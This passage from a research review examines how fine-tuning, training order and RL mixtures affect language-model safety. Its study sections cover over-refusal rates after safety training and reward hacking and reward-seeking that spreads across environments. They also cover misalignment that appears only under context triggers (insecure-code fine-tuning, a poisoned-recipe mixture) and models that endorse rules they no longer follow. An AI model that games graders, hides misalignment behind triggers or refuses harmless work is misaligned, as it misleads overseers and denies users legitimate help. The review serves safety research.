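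Wang and colleagues added the parts one at a time while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on news classification with 10% harmful examples. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests.

| Constraint | Attack success on HarmBench | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original model on all tokens | 73.0% | 89.3% |
| Match it on the 50 safety tokens | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| Weight those tokens by their scores | 51.5% | 89.2% |
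| Also use predictions made without the prompt | 10.5% | 88.7% |
| Reduce their influence later in the answer | 13.5% | 89.1% |

Plain SFT had an attack success rate of 95.0%. Changing how the original model makes its predictions helped the most, while restricting the penalty to 50 tokens helped only slightly. Wang and colleagues did not try the improved predictions with a penalty on all tokens, so the experiment only partly supports the idea that protecting a few tokens is enough.

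PACT kept accuracy on school mathematics at 80.9%, close to plain SFT's 81.7%, but HarmBench attacks still succeeded 29.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues criticize Lisa for restricting the weights too broadly, but they did not test Lisa or a mixing method, so their results do not show whether PACT is better than either.

### Limiting weights and activations together

Peng and colleagues' method also protects particular behaviour, but inside the network. A layer multiplies its input activations h by its weights W. If both change slightly, the change in the result is approximately

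W Δh + ΔW h

Limiting the weight change ΔW does not constrain the first term, and limiting the activation change Δh on known prompts does not constrain the second term on new prompts. Peng and colleagues conclude that training has to limit both. Their argument is strongest when only some of the weights are constrained, because fixing every weight in the network would also fix the activations for a given prompt.

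To limit how the weights change, they record the inputs to selected layers while the original model refuses harmful prompts. They then remove from each update any part that would change those layers' outputs for the recorded inputs. For example, if a layer has two inputs and harmful prompts activate only the first, training can change only the weights on the second.

To limit changes in the activations, they train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They identify the features linked to refusal and, at every update, penalize changes in them on a batch of harmful prompts. The run therefore still uses harmful prompts throughout, but it does not train on written refusals.

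The method had the lowest average harmful score on all four models in the table above, with accuracy close to plain SFT's. On film reviews, its harmful score still rose from 10.5 to 30.8 as the share of harmful examples increased from 5% to 50%, while plain SFT's rose from 72.7 to 82.0. The method's harmful score also rose from 35 to 68 as the learning rate increased to 0.0001, compared with a rise from 53 to 80 for plain SFT.

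### How much of the damage comes from poor settings

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Conference on Language Modeling, 2025), Kim, Kwak and colleagues challenge the need for such methods when the customer's data is harmless. They attribute much of the damage to poor choices of learning rate, batch size and gradient accumulation, which combines the gradients from several batches into one update. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on two instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, and trained for longer when gentler settings slowed learning. The table gives the attack success rate, then answer quality on a scale of 1 to 10.

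| Method | Dolly | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | 15.96%, 4.46 | 18.46%, 4.98 |
| Replay of safety examples | 4.81%, 4.30 | 9.81%, 4.97 |
| Best settings, no safety examples | 4.62%, 4.89 | 8.08%, 4.67 |
| Averaging the parameters | 2.70%, 4.33 | 3.08%, 5.38 |

Better training settings therefore did about as well as replaying safety examples. This agrees with Joshi, Srebro and Malach's finding that gentler second-stage training prevents much forgetting. Kim and colleagues also found that adding random noise to the parameters made the model lose its refusals before its general ability, so large or noisy updates could have the same effect.

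A company would still need safety tests to find good settings, even if it needed no safety examples for training. With tuned settings, the Llama model still gave unsafe answers to 48.9% of WildJailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into answering, compared with 57.5% under ordinary settings. Two other tuned models, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3, had attack success rates of 13.3% and 18.3% on direct harmful requests. The results also depended on the data, since fine-tuning on another instruction dataset, ORCA, caused almost no damage even without special settings.

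The last row of the table uses a running average of the parameters:

average_new = η × average_old + (1 − η) × current parameters

Kim and colleagues say the average retains the safety of the original model. But under the formula as printed, the original parameters make up less than 0.1% of the average after five updates when η = 0.25, the value in their comparison of different weights. The reason for the low attack success rate is therefore unclear.

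The experiments included ten examples that trained the model to be absolutely obedient, but no explicitly harmful answers. Training on these examples raised the attack success rate to 45.8% under ordinary settings and left it at zero under tuned ones. It is uncertain whether tuning would protect a model from data that directly teaches harmful answers, because a run that learns the customer's examples well would learn the harmful ones too.

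### Six training objectives on harmless data

In January 2026, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, kept the learning rate and adapters fixed and varied the loss. Besides SFT and DPO, they tested four objectives:

- Conditional fine-tuning puts a control marker, such as one for safe behaviour, before each prompt.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to misbehave to half of the training prompts, so that the model associates bad behaviour with that instruction.
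- ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss, which makes the preferred answer more probable than a rejected one.
- KL-regularized fine-tuning penalizes movement away from the original model's predictions.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on school mathematics and tested with prompts designed to get around refusals. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, attack success rates were similar across the training objectives. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, the rates had risen most for SFT and DPO. After 800,000 tokens, ORPO had an attack success rate of 8.7% and an accuracy of 60.0%, while inoculation prompting had 9.3% and 73.5%.

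The advantage over SFT is less clear in the averages over all training lengths. On mathematics, the average attack success rate was 6.8% for ORPO, 8.5% for SFT, 10.1% for inoculation prompting and 11.5% for KL regularization. On the engineering, legal and cybersecurity tasks, all six objectives averaged between 10.8% and 12.4%, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. The advantage therefore appears mainly in longer runs, and only ORPO had a lower average than SFT on mathematics.

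The training data also differed between objectives. The rejected answers for DPO and ORPO included unsafe ones, whereas SFT used only the task answers. ORPO is thus partly a joint run on the task and safety. But models trained with DPO on the same kind of unsafe answers still became more vulnerable in long runs, so those answers alone do not explain ORPO's result. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that the SFT term anchors the model while the preference term separates safe answers from unsafe ones.

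A second test asked whether the models agreed with statements typical of manipulative, narcissistic or psychopathic people. Agreement rose in long runs with SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting, but not measurably with ORPO or KL regularization. Inoculation prompting could therefore protect refusals without preventing other changes in behaviour. KL regularization prevented any measurable rise in agreement, even though it had the highest average attack success rate on mathematics.

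## Tests of safety training given before or after capability training

Developers can train a model to behave safely before or after it learns to reason through hard problems. Fine-tuning a safe model on a customer's data is a smaller example of putting safety training first. Researchers have found both large and small losses with each order. The size of the loss depends heavily on what the safety data looks like and how closely later situations resemble it.

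### Three outcomes for a trained behaviour

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with theft, then trains it on something else. The later training may erase the refusals, so that the model helps with theft in any setting and would have to learn to refuse from scratch. The model may instead keep refusing only in familiar contexts, such as a direct question in a chat, but help with the same theft during a task with tools. Or it may keep refusing broadly, even in kinds of task that the safety data never covered.

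A model that fails a safety test may have lost the behaviour, or the test may not bring it out, and a single score cannot distinguish the two. Testing the model in both familiar and unfamiliar settings helps, as does checking how many examples it needs to recover the behaviour. If ten examples are enough, later training probably suppressed the behaviour without erasing it. The same distinctions apply to a bad behaviour that a late safety stage is meant to remove.

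### Safety training after reasoning training

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), who also developed Lisa, studied models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They gave s1.1-32B, a version of Qwen-32B-Instruct already trained to reason, five passes of SFT on 1,000 safety examples. One dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed line of thought and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, has long reasoning before each refusal.

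| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Reasoning average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

The first two rows in effect show what happens when safety training comes first. Qwen-32B-Instruct already gave few harmful answers, and reasoning training more than tripled its harmful score. In the last two rows, safety training comes after reasoning training. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but removed more reasoning ability than reasoning training had added. SafeChain removed about a third of the reasoning gain and left the harmful score nearly twice as high as before reasoning training.

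Results were less consistent on two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by only one point and the harmful score from 50.7 to 42.1. On LIMO-32B, it lowered GPQA by eight points while the harmful score rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5, so the model lost reasoning ability without becoming safer.

Reasoning training also damages safety less in some pipelines. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested OLMo 3, an open model family with published checkpoints from the SFT, DPO and RL stages. On the SORRY-Bench test, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. In the branch trained for long reasoning, the rate fell to 8.9% after SFT and ended at 7.6% after RL. In the ordinary chat branch, it fell to 3.0% after SFT and ended at 3.9% after RL. The DPO stage raised the rate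 in both branches. The branches used different data and objectives, so the gap between them cannot be attributed to reasoning training alone, but neither branch lost its safety the way s1.1-32B did.

### Whether the order or the data causes the cost

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, kept safety training last and changed only the data. They attribute the loss of reasoning ability to training on safety examples written by other models or humans, which pulls the model away from its own way of reasoning. They therefore had the model restate each example's reasoning and answer in its own words. If a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the instructions, they used the original text.

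The test used s1.1-7B, which initially averaged 57.8% on reasoning and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful prompts. STAR-1 and R1-ACT are two more safety datasets with written reasoning.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten data | Safe answers, original data | Safe answers, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
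| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting recovered about three-quarters of the reasoning loss from DirectRefusal but only a fifth of the loss from STAR-1. When Xie and colleagues fixed the number of DirectRefusal examples at 600 and increased the rewritten share from none to all, reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. Most of the loss from DirectRefusal therefore came from the data. Unfamiliar wording may not have been the whole problem, because rewriting a fixed line of thought probably also makes it longer and more varied.

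One run shows that a final stage of safety training does not have to damage reasoning. With adapters, a lower learning rate and rewritten data, the model showed no loss in reasoning, scoring 59.2%, and gave safe answers to 98.7% of harmful prompts. The matching run on the original data is a poor comparison because its safety scores barely changed, so the model seems to have learned almost nothing about safety.

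Other work also suggests that the source of the training answers matters. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) have the reasoning model write its own safety data. An instruction steers it towards refusing harmful requests, a separate safety model filters the answers, and SFT uses those that remain. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) has the model keep writing new answers during training, while a teacher that sees extra context supplies target probabilities for each token. On average across five model configurations, SafeChain's external examples gave the worst safety and reasoning, ThinkSafe's self-written examples did better on both, and continually updated answers did best. This matches what Chen and colleagues found for forgetting in general.

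Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, used RL with a more detailed safety reward. A grader scores four things:

- whether the reasoning assesses the safety of the request
- whether the reasoning and the answer are both free of harmful content
- whether the reasoning and the answer agree
- whether the answer offers useful, safe advice

Each update also includes ordinary reasoning problems. Like SafeGrad, the method uses gradient projection, but to protect reasoning rather than safety. The table shows averages for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

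| Safety training | Safety | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 65.5 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 82.8 | 61.5 |
| RL with a single safety reward | 78.7 | 61.8 |
| SAVeR² | 92.8 | 64.8 |

Sun and colleagues also ran their method without the reasoning problems, so the last stage trained the model only on safety. The model then scored 90.6% on MATH-500, compared with 92.8% before safety training and 93.1% with the full method. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, it scored 30.1%, compared with 39.8% before safety training and 33.7% with the full method. Mixing in reasoning problems therefore helped, although the model lost little mathematical ability without them. Even with the full method, the model lost about six points on LiveCodeBench.

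Safety training after capability training can also make a model refuse more harmless prompts, which reasoning scores don't measure. The SAVeR² version in the table refused 47.7% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with 4.7% for the original model. Adding harmless examples to the training mixture reduced this to 22.3%, and the model still gave safe answers to about 96% of harmful prompts.

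Blanket refusal also makes it harder to tell whether reasoning training erases safety. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on just ten safety examples, its share of safe answers rose from 38.3% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. They conclude that the model had kept its safety knowledge and needed only a few examples to use it again. But after training on ten examples from STAR-1, it answered only 30.2% of the harmless prompts in a similar test, down from 100%. Some of the apparent recovery may come from the model learning to refuse anything that looks suspicious.

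The evidence so far suggests that data and training method, more than order, are the main cause of lost reasoning. But all these comparisons put safety last, so they cannot show the effect of training on the same safety examples first. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a compromise in which its developers first trained general ability with RL, then trained safety, values and general ability together. They did this because they had seen safety decline when training on harder tasks followed safety training.

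### Documents about aligned AI

Safety training can also start before a model learns to chat. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text that included about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems. In one version, the AI systems in these documents had a tempting chance to deceive people or gain power but chose the aligned action, while in another they chose the misaligned action.

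The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions and measured how often each model chose the misaligned one. The synthetic documents covered scenarios similar to the first set of questions but were not written for the second set.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with related documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
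| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO, which included some safety examples. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the first set of questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

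The documents worked almost as well when they were added late. After post-training, the model made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time when the documents were added throughout training, and 15.2% of the time when about a tenth as many were added in the last 1% of base-model training. The average score on seven ability tests fell by two to four points across these versions.

These effects are large, but they were measured on a narrow test. Each scenario in the first set had about 2,800 related documents, and even the other scenarios used the same two-choice format. The models were too weak for realistic agent tasks, and their post-training did not include RL.

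In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the approach on a model similar to the company's o4-mini reasoning model. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and post-training. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. They then trained each copy with SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

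On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copy trained on text about aligned AI still scored best and the one trained on text about misaligned AI still scored worst. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the scenarios without related documents.

In chat, the two sets of documents gave similar results on all but two tests. Documents about aligned AI led to better behaviour in a blackmail scenario, while documents about misaligned AI led to better answers to questions about human well-being. Both copies trained on documents did at least as well as the copy without them, so training on documents about alignment at all may have mattered more than which choice the AI in them made. On agent tasks, such as coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

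The two studies agree on the test they share. OpenAI's documents came to about 340 million tokens, not far below the 500 million that worked late in training for Tice and colleagues, so a shortage of documents does not obviously explain the weak results elsewhere. The behaviour persisted only in a familiar context, but the model may never have learned a broader version for RL to remove. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so the experiment cannot show whether the documents would make later safety training more effective, which may be their main use.

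### What makes early training last

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined what happens when later training data contradicts earlier training documents. They invented a task in which a model chooses a ship for a trade route, either by following a charter of rules or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about following the charter, then on ordinary instructions, and finally on 8,192 examples of the task. In these examples, following the charter and picking the cheapest crew always led to the same choice.

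When the two later pointed to different ships, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. That fell to 13% after the researchers replaced 164 (2%) of the final examples with ones where the assistant violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. In chat, the model still described the rules correctly and endorsed them about as often as before, so a developer who only asked it about its values would have missed the change.

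The model only partly retained rules that never appeared in the final examples. In another run, the final examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. Training on documents about the charter raised the model's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%. The increase was smaller when the documents described those two clauses without showing examples of a model following them.

RL weakened the effect further in a similar test on Gemma-4-26B-A4B. After SFT on examples that fit both motives, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points over a control model. After RL without written reasoning, the difference was 8 points. When the model reasoned before choosing, it sometimes quoted the charter but still picked the cheapest crew.

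*Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with data that showed the model what to do. Each base model wrote documents and reasoned answers for 185,000 prompts, some harmful and some ordinary. For both kinds of prompt, the documents state the goal of the request, the relevant facts and the possible consequences. The models then trained on safety and general tasks together.

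| Base model | Attack success before | Attack success after | General score before | General score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.4% | 8.4% | 29.8 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.1% | 6.6% | 47.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4% | 4.9% | 70.3 | 77.1 |

The models largely kept this safety through later SFT on only general data. They also kept much of it through RL with no safety data or reward, while ordinary base models lost substantially more under the same RL. Part of the gain in general scores may come from learning to answer questions at all, since the starting models had no chat training.

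The results probably differ from Baines and colleagues' because of the later data as well as the earlier data. General instructions rarely teach a model to help with crimes, whereas the 164 ship examples directly rewarded breaking the charter. Zhao and colleagues' tests also consisted of harmful requests and attempts to trick the model in chat. These tests show that refusals can survive across many kinds of prompt, but not that refusals carry over to agent tasks.

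The best evidence that early safety training lasts in agents comes from Plaut, who trained agents for safety on agent tasks and then for helpfulness. The agents kept 84% of their safety gain through the helpfulness training. The starting models had already been through their developers' safety training, but Plaut's safety training changed their behaviour far more than the later helpfulness training did. This suggests that the developers' training had left out much about safety in agent tasks.

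The best time to introduce safety data during pretraining can depend on how the model generates text. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added rewritten harmful texts and example refusals from the start of pretraining, or after 20% or 60% of it, then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics. Starting after 20% gave the safest models with ordinary text generation, but starting at once worked best with a method that discards partial answers likely to turn harmful. A later start also meant less safety data, but more of that data did not consistently make the models safer.

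### Repairing a misaligned model at the end

A final safety stage sometimes has to remove bad behaviour that earlier training introduced by accident. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this with GPT-4o in *Conditional misalignment*. They first fine-tuned the model to write insecure code without warning the user, which can make a model behave badly in general, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. They then fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat.

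After all 10,000 examples, the late stage had removed nearly all the bad behaviour, and the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure-code data from which the model had learned the behaviour. The rate of misaligned answers was about ten times higher, at 0.41%, and most came from two of the eight questions. GPT-4o without this fine-tuning gave none.

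Mixing the two kinds of data from the start hid much more misalignment. Trained on 20% insecure code and 80% good chat examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions but 22.3% of those with the coding instruction. GPT-4.1 reached 31.2% with the same instruction. The runs used different amounts of good data, so they are not a fair comparison of the schedules, but they show that joint training on conflicting examples can teach a model to switch behaviour according to context. In another mixture, recipes were poisonous only when they contained fish. The trained model answered ordinary questions safely but gave some harmful answers when the same questions mentioned fishing or the sea.

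Dubiński and colleagues note that MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar problem in 2025, in research on Anthropic's production RL. After a misaligned model was trained with RL from human feedback, in which people's judgements of its answers shape the reward, its misalignment depended on the context. Good behaviour in chat is therefore weak evidence that a late safety stage has removed misalignment in every context.

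Agent tasks are a likely place for such a problem to remain, because a model acts through tools as well as text. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found cases where a model refused in text while making a prohibited tool call. A final safety stage that rewards only the wording of chat answers gives the model little direct training on which actions to take.

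Adding some agent tasks to that stage may not be enough. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compared models trained to imitate a safe agent with models trained to imitate an agent that ignored safety. Both learned the training tasks about equally easily, but the models that imitated the safe agent had considerably more trouble with new tasks. What counts as safe depends on the task, so an agent that has learned to check before deleting a file has not necessarily learned to check before sending a payment.

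## Tests of behaviours trained inside a joint reinforcement learning mixture

A developer can train for safety and capability in a single RL run instead of in separate stages, using a small share of the data for situations that test honesty or caution. OpenAI tried this in June 2026 and found improvements well beyond the situations it had trained on. But a varied mixture also reinforces any habit that earns reward in many kinds of task, including working out what the grader rewards.

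### Rewarding good behaviour in 5% of the data

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about risks and corrigibility (staying open to correction). A language model then wrote conversations that test these traits in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. In one, a user writing a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease asks whether a study the assistant cited earlier is real. In another, an engineer wants to update the firmware of working warehouse robots so that their lights look brighter for a visitor. Each conversation had its own grading criteria. For the turmeric question, a good answer withdraws the claim and does not invent another citation.

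One model was trained with RL on a mixture of 5% trait conversations and 95% standard RL data. A baseline was trained from the same starting model with the same amount of compute, but only on standard data. On held-out conversations covering seven of the traits, the baseline scored 0.406 and the trait-trained model scored 0.607.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then ran both models on 53 other evaluations, including tests of deception, health advice and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and the mean gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant.

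Sixteen of the evaluations used data from real-world use of OpenAI's models. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these, but the mean gain was only 3.6 points. The improvement makes it less likely that the model behaves well only when it recognizes an artificial test. The small size of the gain suggests that the benefit in ordinary use may be smaller than the overall average.

The mixture did not reduce the model's other abilities, unlike the mixtures of mathematics and chat in which Cai and colleagues found interference. The model's score rose from 71.5% to 76.2% on GPQA and from 23.4% to 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test. Gains this large are surprising when only 5% of the data changed. The error bars in the study's charts reflect variation between test samples, so they don't show how much results would vary if the same training were repeated.

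### Whether the topics or the rewards mattered

Three further models shared the baseline's 95% of standard data but differed in the remaining 5%.

| Conversations in the 5% | What the reward measured | Result compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Health only | Beneficial behaviour | Better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, with a mean gain of 11.3 points |
| All domains except health and science | Beneficial behaviour | Gains on health and mental-health evaluations similar to those of the full trait mixture |
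| All domains | General helpfulness and following instructions | No significant gain on any of 10 evaluations |

The health-only model is the strongest evidence that the behaviour spreads between domains. On a test with impossible coding tasks, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%, although its trait data contained no coding. Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 59.5% to 66.3%. A smaller gain on a general misalignment test, from 84.0% to 87.7%, could be due to chance.

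The full trait mixture significantly improved seven of the same 10 evaluations. The helpfulness model trained on the same conversations, so the gains depended on what the reward measured and not only on the topics. OpenAI's alignment midtraining included no such reward and had no significant effect on agent tasks.

Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that many alignment tests partly measure the same underlying tendencies. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different tests were only weakly correlated (average rank correlation 0.107), but a single common factor explained 28.2% of the variation, compared with the 15.3% to 20.8% expected by chance. This is consistent with a shared tendency such as honesty, though the factor leaves most of the variation unexplained.

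Some of the improvement came with more refusals. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and its refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. On prompts that both models answered, the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, with a mean gain of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, so refusals do not account for all the gains.

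### How well the behaviour survived later pressure

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether the trained behaviours persisted, first with prompts and then with further training. The prompts told the model to adopt a persona, such as a medical adviser who gives misleading guidance. The table shows average scores over five health and mental-health evaluations.

| Prompt | Baseline | Trait-trained model |
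|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Harmful medical persona | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Persona that gives prohibited mental-health answers | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Helpful medical persona | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The harmful medical persona lowered the baseline's score by 0.251 and the trait-trained model's by 0.119. The helpful persona raised both scores by about the same amount, so trait training did not simply make the model ignore its instructions. Because the baseline was matched for compute, this is good evidence that the trait data itself increased resistance to harmful prompts.

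The fine-tuning test is harder to interpret. It trained models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice and measured how far their scores fell.

| Evaluation | Fall without any RL | Fall after trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's behaviour rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

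The trait-trained model's HealthBench score fell almost as far as the comparison model's, so it learned to give bad medical advice. But the bad behaviour spread much less to other subjects. On the three evaluations outside health, its scores fell by 0.26 less on average than the comparison model's.

That comparison model had not undergone any RL, as Jagadeesh and colleagues state in their summary of the work, so it was not the equal-compute baseline. The trait-trained model had undergone a full RL run, 95% of it on standard data, and a long run of ordinary RL might also make a model's behaviour harder to change. The missing comparison is a model with the same amount of standard RL and no trait data, put through the same harmful fine-tuning. Without it, the difference between 0.08 and 0.36 cannot be attributed to the trait conversations.

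The study also cannot show whether mixing was the right schedule. Every model trained on the trait conversations received them in a joint mixture, never as a separate stage. A test of the schedule would place those conversations in the first 5% of updates for one model, in the last 5% for another, and throughout the run for a third. All three would then go through the same harmful fine-tuning. The results show that a behaviour rewarded in a small part of a joint mixture can spread widely, but not whether a short final stage would have done as well or whether its effects would have worn off sooner.

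### A replication with open models

OpenAI did not release its training data or RL environments, so Samyani and Jozdien built their own for *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026). They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with rank-32 adapters for 100 updates. Each update used 32 prompts with 16 answers each, for 51,200 answers in total. Their standard data came from open RL environments with answers that a program can check, including a set of medical exam questions.

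The main results held on this model. Trait training improved the traits in domains left out of training, raised scores on alignment benchmarks and made the model more resistant to harmful personas. The form of persistence that the replication reproduced was therefore resistance to prompts. OpenAI's own comparison of prompt resistance was also better controlled.

Results were much weaker on other models, including Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic conversations were not good enough to improve these models, or that newer models had less room to improve. The second explanation would make the method less useful to developers whose models already behave well on such tests. Training each model on conversations of different quality, and measuring its starting scores, would help distinguish the two explanations.

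### Why variety could also favour reward-seeking

Honesty may have spread because honest answers earned reward across many domains in OpenAI's trait data. An unwanted habit called reward-seeking could spread in the same way. A model might learn to work out what the grader is checking and aim for that, whatever the user asked for. This could earn it reward in coding, mathematics and chat.

*Physics of RL*, an essay with a toy model of this process, divides a model's answers into those that involve reasoning about the reward and those that do not. The average reward in one environment is then

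R = p a + (1 − p) b

where p is the probability of a reward-seeking answer, a is the average reward for such answers, and b is the average reward for the rest. The essay calls b the local skill, because it comes from methods that suit one environment, such as checking the units in a physics problem. The difference a − b is the skill gap.

Training raises R by gradient ascent. The model represents p by its log-odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), and the gradient of R with respect to that number is

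p (1 − p) (a − b)

With a skill gap of 0.3, the gradient is 0.003 when the probability of reward-seeking is 1% and 0.075 when it is 50%. A rare habit therefore grows very slowly at first, even if it earns more reward. Meanwhile, ordinary practice improves the local skill, and if that skill catches up while reward-seeking is still rare, reward-seeking never becomes common. Reward-seeking can become dominant in a single environment if its early advantage is large and the local skill improves slowly, or if the model gets better at reward-seeking especially fast.

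Adding environments can favour reward-seeking over local skills, because reasoning about graders can carry over from one task to another. Suppose training in each environment also reinforces reward-seeking in every other environment, a tenth as strongly as in its own. With 101 environments, reward-seeking in each one is reinforced 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11 times as strongly as it would be alone. If local skills do not carry over, they still improve at their original speed, so reward-seeking is more likely to become common first.

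The essay defines critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking dominates after training. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs. When its frequency p is small, the training push towards it is roughly proportional to p, so reward-seeking that starts ten times rarer needs roughly ten times as many environments. A plot of critical diversity against starting frequency is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. Simulations in which the environments differed in starting skill and in similarity to one another gave the same general pattern.

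The conclusion holds only if reward-seeking helps on average and carries over at least as well as local skills do. The theoretical model also assumes that practice at one way of answering does not improve the other, and that training continues until the trained model stops improving. Readers of the essay raised further objections, including one that the theoretical model should account for the effort needed to learn each skill. If reward-seeking works only in combination with local skill, the trained model may gain more by improving the local skill directly. For example, a model that can identify that a grader rewards correct proofs still needs the skill to write one.

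The same reader pointed out that arithmetic also carries over widely and is not reward-seeking. Variety should therefore favour useful general skills as well as harmful general habits, and the toy model cannot show which will benefit more in a real run.

The argument also applies to sequential training. The toy model trains on every environment in parallel, but brief trials with a sequence of increasingly difficult environments led to qualitatively similar conclusions. Splitting a varied mixture into stages may not prevent reward-seeking if it can carry over from one stage to the next.

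### Measuring which traits spread

A developer could test these ideas by tracking how common a trait becomes during training. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, do this with an equation from evolutionary biology. They give each answer a trait score s, for example 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it does not. The trait level T is the average score over the model's answers. The weight ω is the probability of an answer after an update divided by its probability before. Then

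change in T = Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω × change in s)

The covariance is positive when the update makes answers with the trait more probable. The last term is zero if the score depends only on the text, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model produces it. The term matters for traits measured inside the network, because an update can change how the model represents them.

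Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user. An update multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2 and of the others by 0.95. The share of flattering answers rises to 24%, and this increase of 0.04 equals the covariance between whether an answer flatters and its multiplier. If flattering answers happen to be correct more often, a reward for correctness will also make flattery more common, even though it doesn't measure flattery. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking.

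They first checked the equation in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on an answer's quality. A trait spread if it was more common among good answers and declined if it was more common among bad ones, as the equation requires.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. The reward depended only on correctness, and the suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The trait was how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt suggested it. Over 100 updates, the equation's estimates closely followed the changes they measured directly.

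This match is less impressive than a successful forecast because the equation follows from the definitions, and calculating ω requires the model's probabilities after the update. The experiment shows that a developer can track a hidden side effect from samples, but they cannot use the equation alone to predict before training which traits will spread.

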